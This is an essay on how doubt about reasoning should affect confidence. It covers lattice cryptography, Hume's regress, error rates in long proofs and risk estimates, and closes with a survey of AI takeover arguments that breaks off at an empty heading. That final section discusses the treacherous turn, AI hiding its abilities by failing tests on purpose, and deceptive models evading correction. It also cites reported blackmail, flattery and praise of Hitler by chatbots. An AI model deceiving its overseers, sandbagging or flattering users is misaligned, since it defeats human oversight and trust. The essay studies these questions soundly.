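ML-KEM, a United States standard for exchanging secret keys, is an example. It belongs to lattice cryptography, which researchers developed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. ML-KEM hides secret numbers in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 2 and 5, and we do arithmetic on a clock with 17 hours. Then 3 × 2 + 5 × 5 = 31, which is 14 on this clock, but we publish 15 instead. Anyone could solve exact equations for the secret with school algebra, but the small errors prevent this. With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 289 pairs, but ML-KEM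 has at least 512 unknowns and a much bigger clock.

The argument for the security of such a system looks roughly like this:

1. If an attacker can break the system efficiently, the attacker can solve equations of this kind efficiently. (**Proved.**)
2. Nobody can solve equations of this kind efficiently. (**The hardness assumption.**)
3. So nobody can break the system efficiently.

The argument is valid, but nobody has proved the second premise. The evidence for it is that many capable people have tried to solve such equations efficiently and failed. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Popper would have called the hardness assumption corroborated, but people who encrypt medical records also need a reason to expect that it will hold for the next twenty years.

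Such assumptions sometimes fail. In 2009 Craig Gentry published a celebrated system for computing with encrypted data, but the cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that its standard version is vulnerable to an efficient quantum attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that its designers later withdrew. OpenAI and Anthropic have also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They haven't published the details, but they say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. If so, years of safe use were misleading evidence of security, just as the 906 million cases in which Pólya's conjecture held were misleading evidence that it was true.

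Attacks on cryptography also depend on deductions, which can be faulty. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for a basic lattice problem, which could have undermined lattice-based cryptography as a whole. Experts found an error in it within eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

The newest evidence comes from four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026, reporting results found with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum attack on "structured" lattice problems, in which the equations follow a regular pattern. The pattern makes systems like ML-KEM more efficient but also gives attackers something to exploit. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of independent cryptographers, explains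 that the new attack is faster than earlier ones only for problem sizes far larger than those in use.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for problems of size *n*, and the new one takes *n* to the power 20 log₂ *n*. The new attack is much faster when *n* is 65,536, taking 2⁵¹²⁰ steps instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. But it is much slower when *n* is 256, taking 2¹²⁸⁰ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. ML-KEM uses components of size 256, and its more secure versions use more of them rather than bigger ones. CIRG estimates that the real attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version.

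Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, concludes that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish what people say it means for security. Getting from the theorem to a claim about ML-KEM requires further premises about the sizes in use and the computers that attackers might have.

Experts changed their confidence in the hardness assumption by different amounts. NIST (2026), which sets the standards, said it was still confident in them and urged organisations to adopt them faster. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones, which lack the extra pattern. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, but it expects the attack to improve and wants standards bodies to approve more systems based on other kinds of mathematics. These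 positions are compatible, and none of them gives a reason to doubt the step from the two premises to the conclusion.

Anthropic also said that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard someone tried to break them. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. If companies announced only their successful attacks, outsiders couldn't tell a system that had survived a year of attempts from one that nobody had tested. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Chris Peikert had already made a similar request.

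## How much doubt about reasoning should lower confidence in a conclusion

James Maynard's 1 or 2% doubt about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about people and programs, not the rules of logic. Hardly anyone thinks such doubt is unreasonable. It is less clear how large it should be, and whether someone who admits a little must then admit more. Hume argued that reason alone gives us no place to stop adding doubt.

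### Hume's regress of doubt

Hume grants in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the rules of demonstration are certain, but he points out that the people who apply them are fallible. An algebraist who has just found a proof isn't yet sure of it. He becomes surer each time he goes through it, and surer still when his friends and then other scholars approve it. Hume thought this growing confidence came from past experience of how reliable such checks are, so he concluded that all knowledge "degenerates into probability".

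He extended this to the simplest sums. Nobody is completely certain of a long column of figures, but adding up a column is just adding two numbers many times. If each small addition were certain, Hume argued, the total would be certain too. (One could reply that a long sum also requires us to keep our place, so we can doubt the total without doubting that 2 + 3 = 5.)

This is an early version of the performance reading. In *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, De Pierris considers it much more interesting than the famous argument that follows.

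In that argument, Hume also applied the doubt to our estimates of our own reliability. Suppose we have solved an equation, and our record suggests that we get such equations right 95% of the time. The 95% is also a judgment that may be mistaken. Hume thought reason obliges us to allow for this, and that doing so must weaken our confidence in the solution a little further. But our estimate of how well we estimate is fallible too, and so on forever. He argued that an endless series of reductions, however small each one is, leaves nothing of the original belief.

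*Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (Millican, 2018) explains that Hume used "nothing" to mean having no opinion either way, not being certain that the solution is wrong. Hume knew that nobody ends up in this state. He wrote that nature forces us to judge just as it forces us to breathe, and that after a round or two of doubt, further doubts become too strained to affect us. He took this to show that belief depends on more than reasoning, but he said he could find no error in the argument.

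### Why the regress fails

Other philosophers have found several errors, including the assumption that doubt about an estimate always lowers it. Suppose we think our true success rate is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, instead of being sure it is 95%. The chance that we solved this equation correctly is still 95%, the average of the two. Doubt about the estimate should lower it only if we have some reason to think it was too high. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid similarly objected that if we examine our first judgment and find in its favour, that should strengthen it.

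Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, think the mistake in Hume's argument is in the arithmetic. Unreliable people sometimes get sums right, so the probability that a sum is correct has to include the chance of that happening. Many of Hume's readers have left this out and supposed that the probability is just the chance that the sum is correct if we are reliable, multiplied by the chance that we are reliable.

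Let A be "the sum is correct" and B a favourable claim about our reliability, and suppose that A has probability 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false. If we take B for granted, the probability of A is 0.9. Now suppose we doubt B, because it depends in the same way on a further claim C, which we take for granted. B then has probability 0.9, and A has probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86.

Doubting C as well lowers the probability of A to 0.844. If we keep adding doubts forever, it approaches 5/6, or about 0.833. The probability rises instead, from 0.55 towards 0.6, if we replace 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.8 and 0.3 and start each round by giving the last claim a probability of 0.5. In both cases, each new doubt changes the probability less than the one before.

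Even if the doubts did multiply, the product wouldn't have to be zero. Suppose the first doubt multiplies our confidence by 0.9, and each later doubt is half the size of the one before it, so the next factors are 0.95, 0.975 and so on. The product then converges to about 0.81. Quine made this kind of objection in his lectures on Hume. Peijnenburg and Atkinson consider it irrelevant, because it works only if the doubts shrink quickly and Hume never suggested that they do. But Hume was wrong to claim that the result is the same however small the doubts are.

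Millican objects that nothing obliges us to start the regress. Suppose a wrong solution to the equation would cost us $1,000 and somebody offers us insurance. That gives us a reason to ask how reliable we are, and if the answer is 95%, a fair price is $50. To go up another level, we would need new information, such as a record showing that our past estimates of our own reliability were always three points too high. We should then lower the 95% to 92% and be willing to pay $80, but we would still have no reason to change the solution. At the next level up, we would almost certainly have no such record, and so no basis for a further correction.

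Hume left the argument out of his 1748 book, and Millican suspects that Hume noticed the problem when he tried to think of examples. Only the argument's first step survives, which is that we should allow for our own fallibility once, using whatever evidence we have about it.

### Errors over many steps

Doubt about reasoning should lower confidence more when an argument is long, but how much more depends on how the steps fit together. If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If each step has a 99% chance, that falls to about 37%.

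Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that if each step is 99.9% likely to be correct, a proof of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. One of the proofs they analyse, a computer-assisted proof of Pythagoras's theorem, contains more than 18,000 claims. Simply multiplying the probabilities implies that a person who worked through all of them would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere. Even if that is true, it would be absurd to doubt the theorem because of it.

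Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. In an extreme case, the only possible mistake is that we have misunderstood a symbol that appears in all 100 steps, and the chance of that is 1%. Each step then has a 99% chance of being right, and so does the whole argument, whereas multiplying would give 37%.

Even when we don't know how errors are related, we can put an upper limit on the chance of error by adding up the uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The same reasoning applies to steps. If each of 100 steps is 99.9% likely to be correct, the chance of any error is at most 10%. If each is 99% likely to be correct, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

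For a given error rate per step, a chain of reasoning is more likely to be free of errors if its errors tend to occur together. But when checkers tend to miss the same mistakes, those mistakes are more likely to get past all of them. Suppose two referees each miss a certain kind of mistake 10% of the time. If they work independently, both miss it 1% of the time. If they learned the subject from the same misleading textbook, both could miss it as much as 10% of the time. A mistake can get past many readers, as the one in Kempe's proof did for eleven years.

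Multiplying also assumes that every step is essential. Suppose we can rehearse tonight if the hall is free and either Ann or Bob remembers a key. We are 10% doubtful that the hall is free and 20% doubtful that each person will remember. We lack a key only if both forget, which can't be more likely than Ann forgetting, so the doubt about the rehearsal is at most 30%, rather than the 50% we get by adding all three doubts.

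Separate arguments for the same conclusion help in the same way. A single chain of 200 steps, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has an 18% chance of containing an error. With two independent arguments of 100 such steps each, the chance that both contain an error is less than 1%. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) uses a model that treats mathematicians as error-prone machines to show that, other things being equal, a claim deserves more belief if several distinct lines of reasoning support it.

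Viteri and DeDeo think mathematicians can be so sure of long proofs because the claims in them support one another. They mapped which claims depend on which in 48 proofs written with Coq, a proof-checking program like Lean, and in four human works. Most of the proofs were networks, with many routes between any two claims. In their model, a claim also supports the claims it was derived from, as when the obvious truth of 1 + 1 = 2 makes us trust the axioms that lead to it. Even with an error rate of 1% per step, the average belief in the final theorem was above 90% in every case, which couldn't happen in a long simple chain.

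However, their model describes how confident a reasoner becomes, and a reasoner can become confident of something false. One of the four human works is Spinoza's *Ethics*, which sets out a theory of God and human freedom in the style of Euclid. The model assigns about 91% confidence to the book's conclusion, but few philosophers think Spinoza proved it.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

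Small doubts about an argument matter most when its conclusion is that something is extremely unlikely. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is right. Let X be "the catastrophe happens" and A be "the argument is sound", which here means its theory and model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct.

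The catastrophe can happen in two ways, with the argument sound or with it unsound. These exclude each other and cover every case, so we can add their probabilities:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. So

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X|A), which is one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, there is one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. Then

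P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would have changed it only to 9.99%.

Is one in a thousand a fair estimate for a hidden flaw? Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes, all of it from 2008 or earlier:

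- Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of the cases in which they gave a drug.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
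- Audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of around 88%.

None of these figures measures how often a safety argument contains a flaw that affects its conclusion. Some may overstate that rate, because most rounding errors are harmless and physicists writing a safety report have more time than nurses. The retraction figure may understate it, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Given this evidence, an estimate of one in a thousand looks reasonable, or even optimistic, but one in a billion looks indefensible.

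Mistakes in theories and models are harder to count. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know that radioactivity helps to keep it warm, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed that mistake.

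Their main example comes from particle physics. In 1999, physicists argued that a new American collider had less than two chances in a billion per year of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The argument took about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%. It did have a flaw, because it partly relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for billions of years. Anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that survived, even if most planets don't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

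After correcting the flaw, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original argument was unsound but its reassuring conclusion was still right. This shows how much depends on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate, but they think anyone who assigns it a very low value should give a reason.

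A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can provide such a reason. A 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes gave three arguments. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost immediately. If they don't, they are still unlikely to have the combination of properties that would make them dangerous. If they did have those properties, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 study, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A probability that low can only be conditional on the physics being right. As an overall probability, it would require more confidence in the argument than anyone's track record could justify.

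Ord and colleagues also apply their formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they are right and the risk is one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. In this example, doubting their argument reduces its effect on the estimate but doesn't start a regress.

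### Doubts that both sides share

The formula applies to any assumption, including very general ones. Suppose a hydrologist calculates that a river has a 30% chance of flooding a new housing estate within thirty years. A resident objects that the calculation depends on logic, memory and the regularity of nature, none of which anyone can prove without relying on it.

Suppose logic and these background assumptions have a combined probability of 0.999. If they hold, the chance of a flood is 0.3, which contributes 0.999 × 0.3 = 0.2997 to the total. If they don't, we may have no idea how likely a flood is, but its probability is still between 0 and 1, so this case contributes between 0 and 0.001. The total chance of a flood is therefore between 0.2997 and 0.3007, and the chance that the estate stays dry is between 0.6993 and 0.7003. The objection hardly changes either figure, and someone who expects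 the estate to stay dry relies on the same assumptions as someone who expects a flood.

Now suppose the resident instead doubts the bridging premise that the river will behave as it did in the decades covered by the hydrologist's data. If we give this premise a probability of 0.6, the case where it holds contributes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the chance of a flood. The 0.4 probability that it fails could add anything from 0 to 0.4, so the total chance of a flood is between 0.18 and 0.58.

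To narrow this down, we need to know how likely a flood is if the premise is false. If the most likely reason for it to be false is that someone will cut down the forest upstream, the chance of a flood might then be 50%, and the total is 38%. If the most likely reason is that someone will build a dam, the chance might be 5%, and the total is 20%. If a flood is 30% likely whether or not the premise is true, doubting the premise doesn't change the total. So if the resident says the hydrologist might be wrong about the river, she also has to say in which direction.

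If every deduction rested on induction, as the inductivist claims, we would have a reason to be slightly less sure of logic, but this doubt would affect the conclusions we argue against as well as the ones we argue for. A doubt can favour one side only if it is about something that the other side alone relies on.

Very small probabilities seem to be an exception. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and we have 0.001 of doubt about the regularity of nature, the overall risk could be as high as about 0.001, but only if a breakdown of that regularity would make the catastrophe certain. Even then, such a doubt usually doesn't help us decide what to do. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, and answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. Similarly, if nature stops being regular, a collider may be no more dangerous switched on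 than switched off. The possibility of an overlooked reaction inside the collider does matter to the decision, because such a reaction can do harm only if somebody switches the collider on.

The figure of 0.999 also hides the difference between logic and the other assumptions. It makes sense to ask how likely a flood would be if nature stopped being regular at midnight, even if nobody can answer, but it may make no sense to ask how likely one would be "given that logic fails". Standard probability theory assigns 1 to every logical truth, so it assigns 0 to the statement that some logical truth is false. The probability of X given Y is normally the probability of both divided by the probability of Y, which here would be 0 divided by 0. Some logicians avoid the division by treating conditional probabilities as basic, but it is unclear what evidence we could use to estimate this one.

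We also used logic to get the limits of 0.2997 and 0.3007, since we took it that the assumptions either hold or don't. Our calculation therefore makes more sense if the 0.001 stands for doubts we can describe, such as that we made a mistake, or that Vann McGee was right and modus ponens fails for an "if" inside another "if". We can check the hydrologist's calculation for mistakes and for inferences of that kind.

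## Theory and extrapolation in arguments about advanced AI

People in the dispute about advanced AI disagree about what to believe when a good track record conflicts with an argument about systems that nobody has built. Hardly any of them doubt modus ponens or the regularity of nature. AI models mostly help their users today, but some researchers argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would probably take control of the world from us. Their critics answer that nobody should trust a long chain of reasoning over what everyone can observe.

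### A fraud with an excellent record

Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) addresses this with a dialogue about a financial fraud. A Spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated points out that everyone who invested with its founder, Bernie Bankman, got back 144% of their money two years later. The Spokesperson urges the audience to ignore elaborate theories about Bankman's motives and expect the same return for the next investors. An Epistemologist replies that a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, would have produced the same record.

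Let X be "past investors got 144%" and Y be "the next investors will get 144%". People have observed X, but they haven't observed Y or "if X, then Y". Since X has been observed, any doubt about Y is doubt about this conditional, which is like the premise that deductivists add to the argument about black ravens. The Epistemologist's rival conditional, "if X, then not Y", is also unobserved, so both conditionals need support from something besides the payments.

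Both sides have to infer whether Bankman is honest. The payments are evidence of honesty only if an honest man is more likely to make them than a fraudster, and a fraudster who hopes for bigger deposits has as much reason to pay the first investors as an honest man does. We therefore have to ask how common each kind of person is, and how hard it is to earn 20% every year.

The Epistemologist can't predict when the scheme will collapse, so the Spokesperson calls the theory unfalsifiable. The reply uses the example of a coin found in the street. A single toss can refute "this coin always lands heads" but not "this coin is fair", yet that is no reason to believe that the coin always lands heads.

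A Scientist in the audience still feels that predicting more of the same is more empirical, but doesn't expect Bankman to keep paying 20% a year after a nuclear war. The Scientist suggests extrapolating only within the context of our observations. Choosing that context also takes theory. Somebody could object that all our measurements of the electron's mass up to 2024 come from the context "before 2025", so we can't use them to predict its mass in later years.

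Yudkowsky concedes that sometimes we can do no better than predict that a pattern will continue. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century, and the best prediction is that they will get the same figure next year. As far as anyone knows, an electron has no smaller parts, and no other evidence suggests that its mass will change. Bankman, by contrast, has motives and accounts, and people know a good deal about how both work. This fits Norton's view that facts about a subject, rather than a general rule, make an induction reasonable.

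The dialogue then applies the lesson to AI. Early models can't plan against people, so their good behaviour is little evidence about how models that can will behave. Companies train somewhat more capable models to stop talking about such plans. Still more capable models would know what their developers wanted to see and show it to them, and the most capable would act against people once they expected to win.

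Many commenters liked the first part of the dialogue much better than the part about AI. Several called the Spokesperson a straw man. One reviewer looked for people who argue that AI is safe because it hasn't killed everyone yet, and found none. Another reader answered that people who dismiss extinction as a "hypothetical risk" rely on the same intuition without stating it.

A more useful objection is that the Spokesperson is a bad empiricist. A good one would use all the evidence, including the returns on ordinary investments and the long record of financial frauds. People who promise high returns without risk have usually turned out to be swindlers, so induction alone is enough to condemn Bankman. Some readers replied that we still need a theory to decide whether to group the next payment with Bankman's earlier payments or with the promises of people like him. We do, but in this case we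 can test the choice against many past frauds, where only the second grouping predicted the investors' losses.

Nobody has a similar list of superintelligent systems that stayed friendly and ones that didn't. So neither people who expect disaster from AI nor people who don't can use the easiest way to see through Bankman.

### Estimates without a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore numerical estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate to a sceptic, namely induction, deduction and judgment, and think all three fail.

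Induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer assessing a driver can use other drivers in the same city. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. Yudkowsky would probably agree, since the Epistemologist in his dialogue accepts a forecast from past cases only if there is one defensible reference class and the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to one another, as with this year's holiday shopping. Superintelligence clearly doesn't meet that standard.

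Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to reasoning about events that nobody has seen. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid large enough to destroy civilisation, although they have observed only small impacts. They have observed thousands, enough to know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Physics provides the bridging premise that lets them reason from small impacts to large ones.

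In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, no theory supports predictions about AI the way physics supports predictions about asteroid impacts. Some forecasters assume that an AI as capable as a person will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of impacts, and even if it is right, it doesn't help predict whether people would stay in control of the AI.

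This leaves personal judgment, and judgments vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 0.38%. Those records don't settle which group is right, because errors about very small probabilities barely affect them. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. She will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, yet under a common scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell from their results which of the two is better.

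Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using such numbers to justify restrictions on AI development, and they expect that restrictions would increase the risk. One reader objected that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for holding the two sides to different standards is political. They think anyone who wants the state to limit people's freedom owes those people a justification. This is a reasonable rule for governments, but it has no bearing on how likely a takeover is.

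*But AI is Different*, an essay on the same dispute, attributes the wide range of estimates to a single premise, "AI is different." It calls the premise self-sealing because its defenders can use it to reject any comparison. When someone argues that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, the defenders reply that AI will be more capable and more alien than any population. When someone points out that companies haven't replaced their programmers with computing power, the defenders reply that a better system will find a way around whatever holds progress back now.

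The essay adds that arguments of this kind have a bad record. Its example, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is the Russian revolutionaries who debated at length whether to put their faith in "the working class" or "the people". None of them anticipated how much economic development would depend on dispersed knowledge and entrepreneurs. Historians with access to archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so people reasoning about superintelligence without any historical record should be even less confident.

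An AI agent called Luci replied in the comments that if we know so little, "AI is relevantly like earlier technologies" is as shaky as "AI is different". The reply is right about confident comparisons, but we can often examine a particular difference. We can't tell whether people could control AI just from the fact that it runs on silicon. But the ability to copy itself onto thousands of computers would matter a great deal, because people who had locked up one copy would still have to find the others.

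### The demand for predictions that can fail

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They think a theory about how training shapes AI systems should make testable predictions about existing systems, though they don't demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence.

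Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods produce strange motives that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. Their evidence includes a Claude model resorting to blackmail, Grok praising Hitler, and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognisably human kinds of misbehaviour, so they support a theory of human-like drives better than a theory of alien ones.

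This argument is very different from the Spokesperson's. Its proponents treat the motives of AI systems as a hidden fact and ask which answer makes the observations more likely, as the Epistemologist recommends. The reviewer who had looked for real-life Spokespersons pointed out this difference and suggested two ways to dispute the result. First, an alien creature that wanted to persuade or threaten people would use human language, so both theories predict much of the same behaviour. Second, some of what chatbots do is rather alien, such as their reactions to inputs designed to confuse them.

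Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that friendly talk is weak evidence of friendliness in a model that a company has trained to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues are right that listing possible motives doesn't make any of them probable. However, we trust the coworker partly because people have shared food at work for generations and we know roughly how human motives develop. The dispute between the two sides is over how training produces motives in an AI.

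Defenders of the takeover argument also discount good behaviour because some of the behaviour they predict would appear only in more capable systems. A model that can't plan a deception won't carry one out, so its good behaviour doesn't show whether a more capable model would deceive. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory easy to protect from contrary evidence, since its defenders can always say that models aren't yet capable enough to be dangerous. They could answer much of this objection by stating in advance which abilities should lead to which behaviour.

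### When good behaviour stops being evidence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested keeping an advanced AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replied that a hostile AI would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop. He called the moment when it changed its behaviour the "treacherous turn".

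John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist, because a lot of suffering seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to tell whether it does. In both debates, one side appeals to a mind far beyond ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

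The theist's reply may undermine everyday moral judgment. Someone who takes it seriously and finds a badly injured child in a wood has no idea whether helping would frustrate some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similar effect, though only on our beliefs about AI. Bostrom also allowed that an AI might hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose. If so, Danaher asks, how do we know that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, both famous systems then, isn't already biding its time?

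Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to reject the idea as absurd, because it applies Hume's scepticism about induction only to AI, and people rightly ignore that scepticism when they expect the sun to rise. The other is to accept the idea and shut down all AI research at once. He doesn't choose between them, but asks the participants to settle how probable a scenario has to be, beyond merely possible, before it should count.

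The comparison with Hume seems wrong. Hume's doubt applies to every loaf of bread equally and gives us no reason to expect the next loaf to be different. Bostrom describes a motive for a system to change its behaviour at a particular time, and only a system that can recognise a test and plan around it could act on that motive. In 2015 there was good independent evidence that a self-driving car couldn't do this.

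Good behaviour is also some evidence against hostility unless a hostile system would never give itself away. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile and hiding it. If a hostile system would pass every test, that probability should still be 10% after a thousand passes. But if it had an independent 1% chance of slipping up in each test, a thousand passes should reduce the probability to about one in 200,000. Real tests aren't independent, because a system that recognises one will probably recognise others like it, so the right figure lies somewhere in between. The answer to Danaher's question about probability therefore depends partly on how often a deceptive system would slip up.

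### One takeover argument, layer by layer

Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning for a takeover before they assess its critics. It starts from King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. People find it hard to specify what they really want, so an AI may end up with a goal that they didn't intend. When they try to correct it, it will resist, because it can't achieve its goal if they switch it off or change the goal. Many versions add that the AI will keep improving its own design and so leave people behind quickly. A simplified version goes:

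1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals and far exceed human abilities.
2. Training will give at least one of these systems a goal that conflicts with human interests.
3. Any such system with a conflicting goal will try to gain power over people.
4. If such a system tries to gain power over people, they won't be able to stop it.
5. So an AI system will gain power over people.

The argument is valid, and we can sort what it relies on into layers:

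| Layer | What it contributes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The step from 1–4 to 5 | The ordinary rules of inference |
| Background assumptions | Memory is reliable and nature stays regular | Whatever entitles anyone to them |
| Goal-directed systems | Premise 3 and part of premise 1 | Reasoning about means and ends, and some theorems |
| Training | Premise 2 | Comparisons with evolution, and experience with existing models |
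| Human response | Premise 4 | The expected gap in ability, and the possibility of deception |

Nobody in the debate rejects the first two layers, and doubts about them would affect a forecast of safety as much as a forecast of disaster. The disagreements begin with goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that "goal-directed" is vague and may mean different things to different people. A system might pursue goals only in the sense that it completes the tasks people give it, or it might steer the world towards one outcome for years. If premise 1 is true only in the first sense and premise 3 only in the second, the argument isn't valid.

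*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges premise 3 more directly. Defenders usually support the premise by observing that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal. It doesn't follow that the AI will pursue power, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Most people could do more of what they want if they had their neighbour's savings, but few steal them. A defender therefore has to show that the AI would care so little about the consequences for people that it would seek power anyway, and whether it would depends heavily on what training produces.

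Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection. It would have been hard to predict that evolution would produce creatures who enjoy ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains little information and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, directly adjusts all the connections in the network. They think this is more like a child's learning than like evolution. If everyone around a child condemns lending money at interest, the child will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

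This is a good objection to the comparison with evolution, but comparing AI with children also needs a bridging premise, because children, unlike networks, start with human instincts. Experiments on how training generalises are likely to be more informative than either comparison.

The two sides also disagree about whether people will be able to correct faults in AI systems in time. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas then have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary. They expect a long stage in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and in which people can find and correct faults. They credit this kind of correction with making language models much more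 controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, one day they will all be adults and will roast their masters. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. The story does make a serious point, though, which is that slow progress gives engineers more time but helps them only with faults that appear early. If a system can hide its aims, correcting its visible faults may leave those aims unchanged.

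Two people can agree about most of this argument and still give its conclusion very different probabilities. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, reaches a probability of about 41% for the conclusion by this route. Someone who agrees about premises 1 and 4 but gives premises 2 and 3 only a 30% chance each gets about 6%. They reason in the same way and disagree only about what training produces and what goal-directed systems do.

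### A theorem about power

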